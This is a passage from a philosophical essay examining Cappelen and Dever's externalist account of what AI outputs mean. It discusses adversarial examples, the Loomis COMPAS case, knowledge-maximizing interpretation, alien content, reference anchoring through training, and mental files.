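which means that, on average, the feature goes with the correct label. It is robustly useful if

E[inf over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0,

where δ ranges over the small changes an attacker may make. In other words, the feature still goes with the correct label after the attacker has done his worst. A feature that meets the first condition but not the second helps a network with ordinary photographs and gives an attacker something to exploit.

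To find out whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong. They altered each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier put it in a different class, and gave it that class as its label. In one version, every picture of a dog had the label "cat" and every picture of a cat had the label "bird". A new network trained on these images learned to recognise cats from pictures that look to people like dogs. A web version of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* reports that the network got 44% right when tested on normal photographs with their normal labels, where guessing would get about 10%.

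The result partly supports Cappelen and Dever, because it indicates that networks rely on patterns quite unlike the ears and tails that people look for. But those patterns also predicted the classes of photographs not used in training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that S fits the training cases by coincidence. In contrast to Cappelen and Dever, Ilyas and colleagues say that for a network trained only for accuracy, ears are no more natural a feature than any other equally predictive pattern.

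*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenged their account by questioning whether these fragile patterns are really useful features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with mislabelled images and again found that networks could learn from them, but they argue that the account explains only some adversarial images. They altered images with a standard attack, then cropped, mirrored and slightly rotated them and shifted their colours. About 95% kept the wrong label that the attacker had chosen. They also made images that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. After the same changes, the network labelled about 86% of these correctly again. Crawford and colleagues call such cases adversarial bugs, blind spots of one particular trained network, though they think there is probably a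 continuum between the two kinds of image.

The difference matters for property S. When many networks call an altered picture of a dog a cat because it contains a faint pattern that really correlates with cats, they have plausibly detected that pattern correctly. This is less plausible for a bug that disappears when someone mirrors the picture. If S were widened to include such bugs, it would be whatever makes this network respond, and the network could never respond wrongly, which is also the problem with the crudest causal theory of content.

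A rival explanation has less to do with what networks track than with how they store it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to the way networks store more features than they have dimensions, which makes the features overlap. Three lines on a flat sheet, for example, cannot all be at right angles to each other, so movement along one of them also registers on another. An attacker may be able to exploit this overlap. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the overlap changed the network's resistance to attack, and that changing the resistance changed the overlap. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this with the older account. Training a network on adversarial images makes it stop using fragile features, which leaves fewer to store. The paper still describes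 the origin of adversarial examples as an open area of research. So Cappelen and Dever were too quick to assume that these images reveal the property a network is really tracking, since some of them may reveal only interference between features.

### Whether reliability leads back to content

Cappelen and Dever end their discussion with the conjecture that anyone who worked out a satisfactory theory of reliability and evidence for these systems would have come very close to a theory of content. The conjecture has some merit, because to call a detector reliable, one has to say what it is reliable about and in what conditions. Someone who says that it is supposed to flash for stop signs on ordinary roads has given it a function and a way to fail, which is most of what a teleosemantic theory requires.

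A theory of evidence needs no account of what a signal is supposed to indicate. When a stop-sign detector flashes its light, the flash is evidence of a stop sign, but also of a red octagon, a road junction and a camera with a working battery. If the flash has a content, it presumably means only one of these. Choosing the one for which the evidence is strongest would give the wrong result. The flash is better evidence of a working battery than of a stop sign, so it would mean that the battery works, and the detector would almost never be wrong. The builders' purpose or the drivers' use of the detector is what favours stop signs, and neither is part of a theory of evidence.

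The two strategies merge only if someone adds a purpose to the theory of evidence, and there may be no reason to add one. A scientist who infers past rainfall from tree rings can know exactly how far to trust them without supposing that the rings have a purpose. The conjecture is plausible for a theory of what makes something a good stop-sign detector, but not for a theory of what people can learn from the detector's light.

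### What Loomis's score told the judge

The Loomis case is a useful test because a court had to decide how judges may use a score. Cappelen and Dever's philosopher says Loomis was found guilty of taking part in a drive-by shooting and got six years partly because, according to the judge, COMPAS rated him a high risk. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) gives different facts. Loomis denied any part in the shooting. He pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The plea agreement dismissed the other charges but allowed the judge to consider them, and the judge treated the shooting as an aggravating factor. Loomis did get six years' confinement, followed by five years of supervision.

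The judge told Loomis that the COMPAS assessment identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". But he also relied on the seriousness of the crime and on Loomis's record, and later said he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin concluded that he had given the COMPAS score "little or no weight".

The philosopher's description of COMPAS as a machine-learning program is imprecise too. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reports that its maker, Northpointe, described it as logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on a small set of variables. The maker's guide gives the violence score as a weighted sum in which greater age and a later first arrest lower the score, while histories of violence and noncompliance raise it. The company, since renamed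 Equivant, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment has six inputs. COMPAS was hard to understand because the company kept the details secret, not because it was a large neural network.

COMPAS is also not a good example of Alfred's highly reliable software. According to *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), it was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. Equivant objected that the researchers had probably developed and tested their own simple alternative on the same data. The earlier studies that the Wisconsin court reviewed had mixed results. One in New York found the accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 report for California found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners, although a 2010 study there was more favourable. Wisconsin had not yet completed its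 own study, so the judge could not have followed the evidence-only view's advice to consult a local track record.

Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information. The court agreed, but held that he could check the answers about his record that went into the assessment and argue that other facts showed the scores were inaccurate. The court thus treated a score as something that can be wrong. On the evidence-only view, Loomis could dispute only the answers and what people concluded from the score. In practice that might give him most of what he wanted, if everyone knew which conclusions the score supported.

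The court required future reports to warn judges that COMPAS scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not "a particular high-risk individual". Suppose a defendant has joined a drug-treatment programme that the assessment ignores. People with his score may often reoffend even though he is not likely to. The evidence-only view can describe this by calling the score strong evidence about the group and weaker evidence about the man, but a judge can't tell from a bar chart marked "risk" whether it shows the group's risk or the defendant's. Even with the warning, as Rudin and colleagues point out, a judge who doesn't know how much age or past arrests added to the score will find it hard to decide how much the treatment programme should lower it.

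## The remedy of 2021: look to training and use, not to the computation

If the company had allowed it, a judge could have read the formula behind a COMPAS score and found age and past arrests in it. He couldn't identify such factors by reading SmartCredit's formula, because its weights have no labels. Cappelen and Dever think this matters less than it seems to, because the weights are the wrong place to look for what a score means.

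Cappelen and Dever's remedy, which they call de-anthropocentrized externalism, combines three claims. First, what an AI system's output means depends largely on facts outside the system, such as how people trained it and what they use it for. Second, existing theories of how outside facts fix meaning describe human beings, so philosophers must remove the human details before applying these theories to machines. Third, there is more than one way to remove them, so philosophers need a rule for choosing among the resulting theories, and the rule is to prefer the one on which people learn the most.

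### Looking outside the network

Cappelen and Dever compare content to money. A dollar bill is worth a dollar because a government issued it and other people accept it, not because of its paper and ink. A forgery with exactly the same paper and ink is worth nothing to anyone who knows where it came from. Cappelen and Dever distinguish vertical explanations, which go down from a thing to its parts, from horizontal ones, which go out to its surroundings. They think content, like the value of money, needs a horizontal explanation.

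If a score is like a banknote, finding nothing about credit in SmartCredit's weights doesn't show that its score means nothing, or that the meaning must be hidden somewhere in the weights. People may draw either conclusion because the program that tests for prime numbers, whose steps we can read, makes the vertical kind look right.

The analogy illustrates externalism but is a weak argument for it. Everyone agrees that the value of money is social, but internalists deny that content is. The argument has to come from cases like Twin Earth, and internalists have replies to those.

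Externalism also leaves open which outside facts matter. Suppose the bank sells a copy of SmartCredit to a firm that uses the number to decide who gets advertisements for expensive loans. The two copies have the same weights and training but different uses, and an externalist still has to say whether 550 means the same thing in both. The line between inside and outside is also hard to draw. In their 2024 paper on alien content, Cappelen and Dever ask whether a database that a system regularly consults is part of the system or part of its surroundings, and whether two copies of a network are internal duplicates if they run on computers of different power.

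The loan officer who can explain a refusal without any brain science shows only that people don't ordinarily need to know what goes on inside the head. Such knowledge could still be relevant, so the example doesn't support externalism. If a man recites a Finnish sentence he has learned by heart, we can look up what the sentence means, but whether he means anything by it depends partly on what is in his head.

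This matters when Lucie asks which considerations led to her score. Suppose two banks train networks on the same cases and use the scores in the same way, but the networks start from different random weights. One network ends up counting Lucie's missed payments against her, while the other counts her postcode against her because people in her street tend to miss payments. Everything outside the two networks is the same, so Lucie cannot learn from their training and use whether her missed payments or her postcode lowered her score.

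Cappelen and Dever allow that a system's internal state may do "some of the work". On that reading, they claim only that it is a mistake to look solely inside the system, which is more modest and easier to accept. Researchers who experiment on a network's internal states rely on outside facts anyway. They can't say that a pattern of activations goes with late payments unless they know which customers paid late.

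### Taking out the human details

The best-known externalist theories describe people. In Kripke's account of names, somebody names a baby, and each later speaker picks up the name intending to use it for the same person as the speaker she got it from. SmartCredit has no intentions, so it can't pick up a name this way. Grice's theory also requires intentions to communicate, and Davidson's requires a creature that perceives things and acts on them.

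Cappelen and Dever try to make such theories more general rather than conclude that they don't apply to machines. They find a detail specific to humans, ask what it contributes to the theory, and replace it with something less specific that makes the same contribution. Their 2024 paper briefly suggests that a follower of Grice might appeal to the programmers' intentions instead of the system's, and that a follower of Davidson might replace perception with data input and action with data output.

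A theory of content can be too general as well as too specific. A theory of animal movement that requires legs leaves out snakes, but one that requires only a change of place includes falling stones. Similarly, a theory of content that requires human intentions leaves out every machine, but one that requires only that something outside a system cause something inside it would attribute content to puddles. Cappelen and Dever want a "sweet spot" between the two.

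They list six differences between AI systems and people that the more general theories have to accommodate:

- People create AI systems on purpose.
- A system like SmartCredit does only a few things, while a human assessor also shops, votes and complains about the weather.
- It is unclear where a system ends. The training data, the programmers and the bank's rule for refusing loans might each count as part of it.
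- Outputs vary in form. They can be numbers, sentences or flashing lights, and a programmer can replace one with another.
- Many systems have a dedicated place in a particular practice, such as a bank's lending.
- A network is a white box and a black box at once, because engineers can read every weight in it but cannot follow what the weights add up to.

Several of these make particular theories harder to apply. An interpreter who follows Davidson tests a guess about what one remark means against everything else the speaker says and does, and with SmartCredit there is hardly anything else to test it against. Others help, because when people build a system to do one job in one institution, there is a record of what it is for, which nobody has for the frog. The point about limited range is now out of date, however, since a current language model does many different things.

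Mścisławski objects to the first difference on the list because it assumes that nobody made human beings on purpose, which he calls a very strong ontological assumption. It is an assumption, but the remedy hardly depends on it. Knowing who built SmartCredit and why helps the interpreter, and we would still know this if people had a designer too.

Mścisławski has a better complaint, which is that Cappelen and Dever don't adequately justify moving from one theory to another. They adapt one theory for the phrase "high risk", another for names, and a third for the act of applying a phrase to a person. He adds that when a theory fits AI badly, they don't say whether the failure is permanent or might disappear with more research or better technology. This is fair, though the book is easier to defend as a demonstration of a method than as a finished theory. In his review, Mahant likewise says the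 book offers framework observations about how an account of AI content should proceed.

### Alex, Bea and Ceres

Philosophers could generalise the same theory in several ways and get different contents for the same output. To choose between them, they have to ask what makes one theory of content better than another. In the 2024 paper, Cappelen and Dever illustrate this question with the name "Aristotle". The name refers to Aristotle because he stands at the start of the chain of uses that leads to ours, which is a metasemantic fact. One can then ask why the chain, rather than the descriptions speakers have in mind, determines the reference. A possible answer is that people use names to pass on information about distant things they track only imperfectly, and names serve that purpose better if chains fix their reference. Cappelen and Dever call answers of this sort meta-metasemantic.

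They take their own rule for choosing from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, along with the example that motivates it, which they retell with the names Alex, Bea and Ceres. Alex wrongly believes that he can read people's characters and histories in their faces. He looks at Bea, a stranger, and decides that she is F, G, H and so on, where each letter stands for some detail of a person's life. All of these details are false of Bea but, by coincidence, true of Ceres, whom he has never seen or heard of.

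Suppose Alex makes 20 judgements of this kind, and 3 more about things he can plainly see, such as that she is standing in front of him. If "she" refers to Ceres, 20 of his 23 judgements are true, compared with only 3 if it refers to Bea. An interpreter who wanted to make as many of his beliefs true as possible would have to say that Alex is thinking about Ceres, which is absurd. An interpreter who counted knowledge instead would correctly choose Bea, because Alex knows the 3 things he can see about her but would know none of the 20 things about Ceres, since he would be right only by luck.

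McGlynn (2012), in *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization*, reports Williamson's suggestion that causal connections matter to reference when they are channels for knowledge. Williamson wants more than causation to explain why Alex's thoughts are about Bea, for two reasons. First, not every causal connection is enough for reference, and a purely causal theory can specify little more than that the connection must be of the right kind. Second, he wants an account that might also cover things that don't cause anything, such as numbers.

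Cappelen and Dever make one large change to Williamson's rule, which is to count the knowledge of the people who interpret the outputs. The original rule maximizes the knowledge of the person whose words need interpreting, but SmartCredit may be incapable of knowing anything. If so, every interpretation of its outputs scores zero, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. In 2024 they mention an alternative, which is to look for some broader state of tracking evidence. Human knowledge would be one kind of this state, and whatever AI systems have would be another.

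The changed rule helps explain why the stop-sign detector's flash doesn't just mean that its battery works. A driver who took it to mean that would learn almost nothing, since she could assume that already. If the flash meant that the photograph had S, the pixel property the network responds to, she would learn nothing, because she cannot grasp S. If it means that there is a stop sign ahead, and the detector is reliable, she learns where the stop signs are. So the rule favours a theory on which the flash is about stop signs.

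### What the rule counts

McGlynn doubts that knowledge explains whom the man is thinking about, even in Williamson's own case. He imagines a version in which the man sees only the stranger's reflection, and his only judgement besides his guesses about her life is that she is standing in front of him. That judgement is now false. The man knows nothing on either interpretation, but he is still thinking about the woman in the mirror.

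In another of McGlynn's cases, Jane is taking part in a trial of a hallucinogenic drug and seems to see several people in her cubicle. Only one of them, Helen, is real. Jane happens to look at Helen and thinks, correctly, "She has green eyes". According to McGlynn, this isn't knowledge, because Jane knows she is going to hallucinate and could easily have been looking at one of the other figures. Yet her thought is still about Helen, so he concludes that the causal connection settles the reference without knowledge.

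Williamson could reply that Jane's connection to Helen would give her knowledge in other circumstances. McGlynn admits he has no counterexample to this weaker claim, but he thinks it makes the link between reference and knowledge too weak to be interesting. The reply may suit Cappelen and Dever better than Williamson, because they use their rule to choose between whole theories of content. Suppose a doctor learns that half of today's SkinVision printouts are random and can't tell which half. She gains no knowledge from the non-random ones, but they still seem to be about moles. Cappelen and Dever's rule could favor a theory on which these printouts are about moles, because of what doctors learn on other days.

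*Fixing Reference by Maximizing Knowledge* (Al-Khalfa, 2025) raises a harder problem about how to count what a speaker knows. Someone meets Jones, a butcher, at the market. The next day he sees Smith raking leaves in the distance, takes him for Jones and thinks "Jones is raking leaves". The name "Jones" still refers to the butcher, so the thought is false if the butcher is asleep. Al-Khalfa lists eight sentences that the speaker accepts, including "Jones is this guy" and "This guy is raking leaves", and counts how many express something the speaker knows. Four do if "Jones" refers to the butcher and six do if it refers to Smith, so the rule of maximizing knowledge wrongly picks Smith.

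But several of the six sentences express the same piece of knowledge, for example that Smith is Smith. If we count pieces of knowledge instead of sentences, the butcher wins by four to two. If the speaker can also think of the butcher as "that guy" from the market, though, he can express everything he knows about the butcher without using the name, so the name could refer to anyone without reducing the knowledge he can express. In one of Al-Khalfa's larger examples, the two interpretations tie at seven each. Counting across a whole community doesn't help either. If 30 people out of 100 confuse the two men and learn a great deal about Smith in one day, the sentence count can still favour Smith.

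These cases concern speakers' knowledge, but Cappelen and Dever also need to say what they are counting. If a flash meant that there is a stop sign ahead and that seven is a prime number, a driver who believed it would gain two pieces of knowledge instead of one. Nobody would accept that interpretation. The obvious way to rule it out is to count only the knowledge drivers want at a junction, which is about stop signs and not arithmetic, but then the rule depends on what people are interested in.

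### Whose interests?

Cappelen and Dever accept this and say that interests are central to their account. When they apply the rule, the meaning of a bank system's classifications can depend on the bank's policies and on what its users are trying to find out, and they leave some questions to speakers' decisions. Mścisławski notes that these interests are human and may differ from the system's. A person may want to know why a bank turned her down, while the system is only minimizing a function.

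People made these systems, so it is neither surprising nor alarming in itself if what their outputs mean depends partly on what users need to know. The dependence is more troubling when users want to know different things. A bank reads SmartCredit's scores to find out who will repay. A regulator might read the same scores to find out how prejudiced the human assessors were when they made the judgements the network learned to imitate. If content depends on users' interests, Lucie's score is a mistake about her when the bank reads it, but an accurate record of the assessors' prejudice when the regulator does.

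Cappelen and Dever could say that the score has two contents, one for each reader. The bank and the regulator could then both be right, but Lucie needs to know which content counts when she appeals. A better reply is that interests matter only when we choose a general theory of content for tools of this kind. If the best theory ties a score's content to the job the bank installed the system to do, the score is about creditworthiness, whatever the regulator wants from it. This gives Lucie something definite to dispute. But the content then depends less on what any particular reader would learn, so the rule no longer guarantees the most knowledge in each case.

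The rule may also be circular, because it makes an output's meaning depend on what we would learn from the output, and what we learn from it seems to depend on what it means.

We can avoid this circularity by treating each interpretation as a supposition. If drivers took the flash to mean that there was a stop sign ahead, we can ask how often they would end up knowing that there was one. We can then ask the same question supposing they took it to mean a red octagon or a working battery, and compare the answers. The comparison requires facts about roads, cameras and drivers, but we don't need to know beforehand what the flash means.

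Someone who holds the evidence-only view can make the same calculation, which weakens this answer. If drivers would come to know about the stop sign whether or not the flash had that content, they could get the same knowledge by treating the flash as evidence, and the content adds nothing. If they would know only because the flash had that content, as we sometimes know things only because someone told us, the account is circular again, because the knowledge is supposed to determine the content. Cappelen and Dever's best option is probably to accept that the knowledge comes from the system's reliability and say that content is needed for something else, such as explaining how a flash can be false. But then it is less clear why the amount of knowledge should determine the content.

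Al-Khalfa discusses a related problem in interpreting people. It is hard to work out what a speaker's words mean without knowing what she believes, and vice versa. Davidson hoped that the principle of charity would let an interpreter work out both at once. Al-Khalfa argues that choosing the interpretation that credits the speaker with the most knowledge will not solve the problem. Two interpretations of the man who saw Smith raking leaves can credit him with the same knowledge and differ only about whom he calls "Jones", so the amount he knows cannot decide between them.

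### Contents that people lack

The 2021 remedy assumes that people and AI systems are similar enough for one sufficiently general theory to cover both. In their 2024 paper, Cappelen and Dever consider the possibility that this assumption is false. A system might have alien contents, which no human thought or sentence has. It might also, or instead, have an alien metasemantics, meaning that its contents depend on facts quite unlike those that fix ours.

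AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, illustrates how alien contents might arise. It learned to estimate the chance of winning from a board position, partly by playing against itself. It may have learned to sort positions into kinds that matter for winning but that no Go player has noticed or could easily describe.

Cappelen and Dever's example is a system that searches medical records, weather data, traffic logs and much else to find out why people in some community are dying younger. It identifies a crucial factor, which is present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor could be an undiscovered disease, which people would only need to name. But it could also cut across all our categories, and we would struggle even to say what sort of thing we were looking for. We would still know that the system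 was sorting things into those that have the factor and those that don't, but we might not know even that much about a program that drew maps by methods it devised itself.

Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways of coping with alien content. One is to look for a content of ours that does a similar job. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so they differ in meaning, but someone who treated every "ouch" as a report would get on well enough. The other is to adopt the alien content. People could introduce a word, "gloobish", for whatever makes the system's red light flash. This is easy if the word just means "has the feature that the system picks out", but then we learn nothing new from it. To make "gloobish" mean the feature itself, people would have to defer to the system in the right way. Cappelen and Dever doubt that the way people defer to each other is suitable, since it may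 involve respecting someone who knows more than we do.

Their example of alien metasemantics is GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained largely on web pages collected by an archive called Common Crawl. They suggest only that what GPT-3 means by "snow is white" might depend on how Common Crawl extracts and stores text. They also see a danger of allowing too many claims about meaning. Someone could claim that his pet rock is saying that it is snowing, on the grounds that rocks mean things by having quartz crystals in certain places.

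To rule out the rock, they compare content with a recession. A recession is a slowdown in economic activity, so creatures without money or jobs could still have one by bartering less, but not by all needing haircuts. Likewise, whatever fixes an alien content has to be the kind of thing that could give rise to content, for example by affecting the conditions under which an output is true. The rock's crystals fail this test. The suggestion about Common Crawl hasn't passed it either, since nobody has explained how a way of storing web pages could make a sentence true in some conditions and false in others.

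When the contents themselves are too strange for this test, Cappelen and Dever suggest asking what contents are for. They imagine an AI that guides the world economy and whose outputs seem to be probability distributions over strategies in certain games. These distributions could count as contents if attributing them made the best sense of how well or badly the system does its job. If the purposes of content also differ between people and machines, Cappelen and Dever would look for something in common at a more general level, and they see no limit in principle to how general that level might have to be.

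The paper is exploratory and does not show that any existing system has alien contents. It leaves the remedy mostly intact for systems like SmartCredit, which people build to answer their own questions. Cappelen and Dever say the contents of those systems need to be our contents. But the paper weakens the case for assuming that externalism carries over to machines. They now stress that theories of what fixes content are true only contingently. Things outside us partly fix the contents of our words because of what we do, such as accepting correction from experts, and if we behaved differently, an internalist theory might fit us. SmartCredit accepts no corrections from experts about what its score means, so an externalist has to appeal to the habits of the people who use it.

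The knowledge-maximizing rule fares worse. A Go player can learn something from AlphaGo's number if he takes it to be the chance of winning, but nothing if he takes it to be about a feature of the board that he can't grasp, so the rule will favour a theory that gives the number a familiar content. If the rule determines which theory is correct, contents that people could never grasp are close to impossible, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 paper. If it is only a guide to the correct theory, it will lead us away from alien contents even where a system has them. Cappelen and Dever could reduce this problem by counting what people would know after learning new concepts, as Go players might if they studied the program's games for long enough. That would allow for contents that people can learn, but not for those of a map that no one could read.

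## Working the remedy through: how an output could say that Lucie is high risk

Cappelen and Dever try out their remedy on a version of SmartCredit that prints the sentence "Lucie is high risk". For the printout to mean what it seems to mean, something has to connect it to Lucie and to the property of being high risk. Something also has to make it a claim that she has the property, since listing the two together isn't enough to make a claim. They use Kripke's account of reference for the property, the theory of mental files for Lucie, and teleosemantics for the claim.

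### Tying "high risk" to a property

Kripke's account of names combines an anchoring event, such as the naming of a baby, with a chain of transmission in which each speaker must intend to use the name for the same thing as the previous speaker. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark doesn't have that intention, and so starts a new chain. A student who learned the name through the original chain can use it to refer to the emperor even if most of what she believes about him is false.

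Kripke extended the account to words for kinds. People point at some samples of yellow metal and call that stuff "gold". The word then applies to anything of the same kind, including gold that nobody has dug up, but not to iron pyrites, however similar the two look. "High risk" is more like "gold" than like "Napoleon", because it is supposed to apply to many people, most of whom the bank has never met.

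The account doesn't fit SmartCredit as it stands. SmartCredit lacks the intentions that a chain requires, and it has had no naming ceremony, since nobody pointed out a risky customer to it and taught it a word. The programmer who typed "high risk" into the program does belong to a chain of English speakers, and *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) argues that the history of a word can be enough for a chatbot's use of it to refer. But the programmer could change those words as easily as SkinVision's. We still need to explain how the network's own sorting of customers comes to be about risk.

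Cappelen and Dever remove the human details by asking what the naming ceremony contributes. It links a word to a thing, so that later uses of the word are about that thing and can be mistaken about it. Training similarly links one output to the people whom the assessors labelled "high risk". On this proposal, training is the anchoring event, and the output stands for the property those people were samples of. After training, the weights stay fixed and are the same in every copy of the program. This could replace the chain of transmission without anyone having to intend anything.

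The proposal allows for false outputs, as a theory of content must. Lucie was not in the training data, and the network may respond to her as it did to the samples even though she lacks the property they had. In that case, the printout is false.

But some of the samples may be mislabelled. Suppose assessors labelled 10,000 people "high risk" and were wrong about 300 of them. The property of being high risk fits 9,700 of the samples, while having struck an assessor as high risk fits all 10,000. If the best fit determined the anchor, the output would be about the assessors' opinions, and none of their labels could count as a mistake. Kripke met a milder form of this difficulty with gold, since a few of the original samples might have been pyrites. He said that the word applies to the kind that almost all of the samples belong to. That answer works for 300 scattered mistakes, but less well if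 the 300 are all tenants of one housing estate. The network will then probably repeat the mistake with the next tenant, and someone could say that the training anchored its output to "high risk or a tenant of that estate". Mścisławski points to the underlying problem, which is that whether a trained system's answers count as correct depends in the end on what its trainers took to be true.

The bank could avoid relying on the assessors' opinions by labelling old customers according to whether they defaulted. Such labels would contain fewer mistakes, but they wouldn't record who was high risk. A customer who had a 40% chance of defaulting and got lucky would be recorded as someone who repaid. Somebody would still have to decide what chance of default counts as high.

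Programmers can also make up training cases. They might describe a person with three missed payments and no savings, label the description "high risk", and write a few thousand more. Then no risky customer has played any part in the anchoring. Kripke's account allows for something similar. In his example, the astronomer Le Verrier names Neptune before anyone has identified it through a telescope, by describing it as the planet that disturbs the orbit of Uranus. The invented customers might likewise amount to a very long description of the property. But descriptions can fail. Astronomers attributed oddities in Mercury's orbit to a planet they called Vulcan, which didn't exist. If the programmers wrongly think that people who often move house are bad at paying their debts, their invented cases will describe a property that isn't quite risk. Anchoring by training doesn't settle whether the network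 is then wrong about risk or right about something else that has no name.

### What the error score might add

Besides choosing the labels, programmers choose how to measure the network's errors during training, and Cappelen and Dever suggest that this choice could also affect what the output means.

They compare two common measures. Suppose the network gives each customer a probability *p* of being high risk, and 1 − *p* of not being. The Brier score takes the difference between each probability and the truth, which is 1 for the class the customer belongs to and 0 for the other, then squares the differences and adds them. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Lower is better for both. For a customer who really is high risk, the scores are:

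| Probability given to "high risk" | Brier score, two classes | Log loss, base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 × 0.99² = 1.9602 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 2 × 0.999² ≈ 1.996 | 3 |

Cappelen and Dever's general formula for the Brier score sums over one class, but their worked example sums over two. The table follows the example. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, sum over one class, which halves the Brier figures. They also point out that multiplying a score by a positive constant doesn't change which forecasts score best, so neither the number of classes summed nor the base of the logarithm matters here.

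The network is badly wrong in both rows, and ten times more confident in the lower one. The extra confidence raises the Brier score by less than 2% but the log loss by 50%. The Brier score has a maximum (2 when it counts both classes), whereas log loss, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, grows without limit as a model becomes confidently wrong. If the network gave even one high-risk customer a zero probability of being high risk, the log loss would be infinite. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that log loss is still often used to train neural networks.

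Cappelen and Dever's example of a rival meaning is "bitcoin speculator or high risk", and the choice of score used in training could favour it. Suppose that 20 of 100 bitcoin speculators are high risk. One network gives all 100 a 0.001 probability of being high risk, and another gives them all 0.6. The networks treat everyone else alike, and the program prints "high risk" for any probability above 0.5. The first network has the better average Brier score for the speculators, 0.40 against 0.64, but the second has the better average log loss, 0.36 against 0.60, because log loss penalises the first network's 20 confident misses so heavily. Programmers who train with log loss may therefore end up with a network that prints "high risk" for every speculator. That output is right about 20 of them if it means "high risk", and about all 100 if it means "bitcoin speculator or high risk".

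Under the knowledge-maximizing rule, the correct reading is supposed to be the one that would give the bank's staff more knowledge. A loan officer who reads the printout as "high risk" will be wrong about 80 speculators. If she reads it as "bitcoin speculator or high risk", she will be right every time but may learn less, since she won't know which of the two applies. If she checks the application form and it shows no bitcoin, she can conclude that the customer is high risk. So the rule seems to favor the odd reading if she has the form. If she doesn't, and speculators are rare, it probably favors the ordinary reading, because she learns what she wants to know and is seldom misled. But the printout's meaning shouldn't depend on whether she has the form. Cappelen and Dever can avoid this by applying the rule to general theories of content instead of single outputs, but then they need to say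 which theory gives the training score the right amount of influence, and they don't.

The rule can also give a third answer. Kim (2024), in *ChatGPT Does Not Mean Anything, Yet*, applied it to GPT-4 and concluded that the model's outputs currently mean nothing. Users don't know in which situations GPT-4 is unreliable, so even when it gives them a true belief, they could easily have got a false one in the same way. On Williamson's view, such a belief isn't knowledge. If no reading of the outputs gives users knowledge, the rule provides no reason to assign the outputs any meaning. A bank that hasn't discovered its network's trouble with speculators is in much the same position as GPT-4's users. Kim's standard is demanding, since most human informants are also unreliable on some subjects without their listeners knowing it, but the rule doesn't specify how demanding the standard should be.

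There is also a limit to how much the choice of score can matter. If a customer's true probability of being high risk is *q*, the expected two-class Brier score for a forecast of *p* is

2(*p* − *q*)² + 2*q*(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. Expected log loss is lowest at the same point. Statisticians call scores of this kind strictly proper. A network that could give every customer her true probability would therefore do best under either score, and the two can pull apart only where the network can't reach the true probabilities. In the bitcoin case, a network that gave all the speculators 0.2 would beat both of the others on both scores.

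Real networks do fall short of the true probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores will rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, add that training searches a restricted family of models that is unlikely to contain the true probabilities. But their main result suggests that a case as crude as the bitcoin one should be rare in a well-trained network. If the programmers could lower the loss just by replacing one output value, such as 0.6, with another, such as 0.2, then a network with a few more layers could make the replacement itself, and thorough training would probably have found it. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as a likely reason why many recent networks are well calibrated, meaning that about 40% of the cases to which they give a probability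 of 40% turn out positive. So the choice of score may affect what a network responds to, but in a good network the effect is likely to be small, which makes it weak grounds for claiming a difference in meaning.

### Which Lucie

Training can't anchor the name "Lucie", because Lucie applied for her mortgage after training ended. The network may not even receive her name, since the program can copy it from the form onto the printout. Cappelen and Dever therefore turn to the theory of mental files, which François Recanati developed from earlier work by Gareth Evans and others. On this theory, thinking about a particular person means having a file in which you collect information about her. The information comes through what Recanati calls epistemically rewarding relations, such as seeing her or hearing about her from a friend. The file is about the person you have those relations to, even if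 someone else fits the information in it better, so Alex's file is on Bea, not Ceres.

The bank's record of Lucie looks a lot like such a file. SmartCredit has never seen her or heard anyone talk about her, so Cappelen and Dever need a broader notion of an epistemically rewarding relation. That notion could include, for example, the bank receiving payroll data from her employer or a report from a previous lender.

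Evans held that a file containing information from more than one person is about the dominant causal source of that information, and he used a story to show how the dominant source can change. A young man known as Turnip leaves his village. About fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the few villagers who remember Turnip mistake the stranger for him. They call him "Turnip", and the younger villagers pick the name up. When the old people use the name, Evans says, they still refer to the man who left, and what they say about him is mostly false. But nearly everything the younger villagers associate with the name comes from the hermit, and once the old people have died, it can become his name. The simplest version of Kripke's account has trouble explaining this, because the chain of uses still leads back to the man who left. Evans adds that if the old villagers had passed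 on enough rich and important information about the young man, he could have remained the dominant source for everyone.

Credit records get mixed up too. Suppose Lucie's has 40 entries, of which 32 are hers and 8 belong to another customer of the same name. Those 8 include all the missed payments and account for nearly all of the low score. If the dominant source is the one that supplied the most entries, the printout is about our Lucie and is false. If it is the one that did most to produce the score, the printout is about the other woman and may well be true. Evans's remark about rich and important information suggests that he wouldn't just count entries, but he gives no formula for weighing them. Mścisławski observes that adding the knowledge-maximizing rule to mental files raises the question of whether to maximize general or specific knowledge. This matters here because the bank might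 gain more knowledge overall by taking the printout to be about the other woman, even though our Lucie is the one applying for a mortgage.

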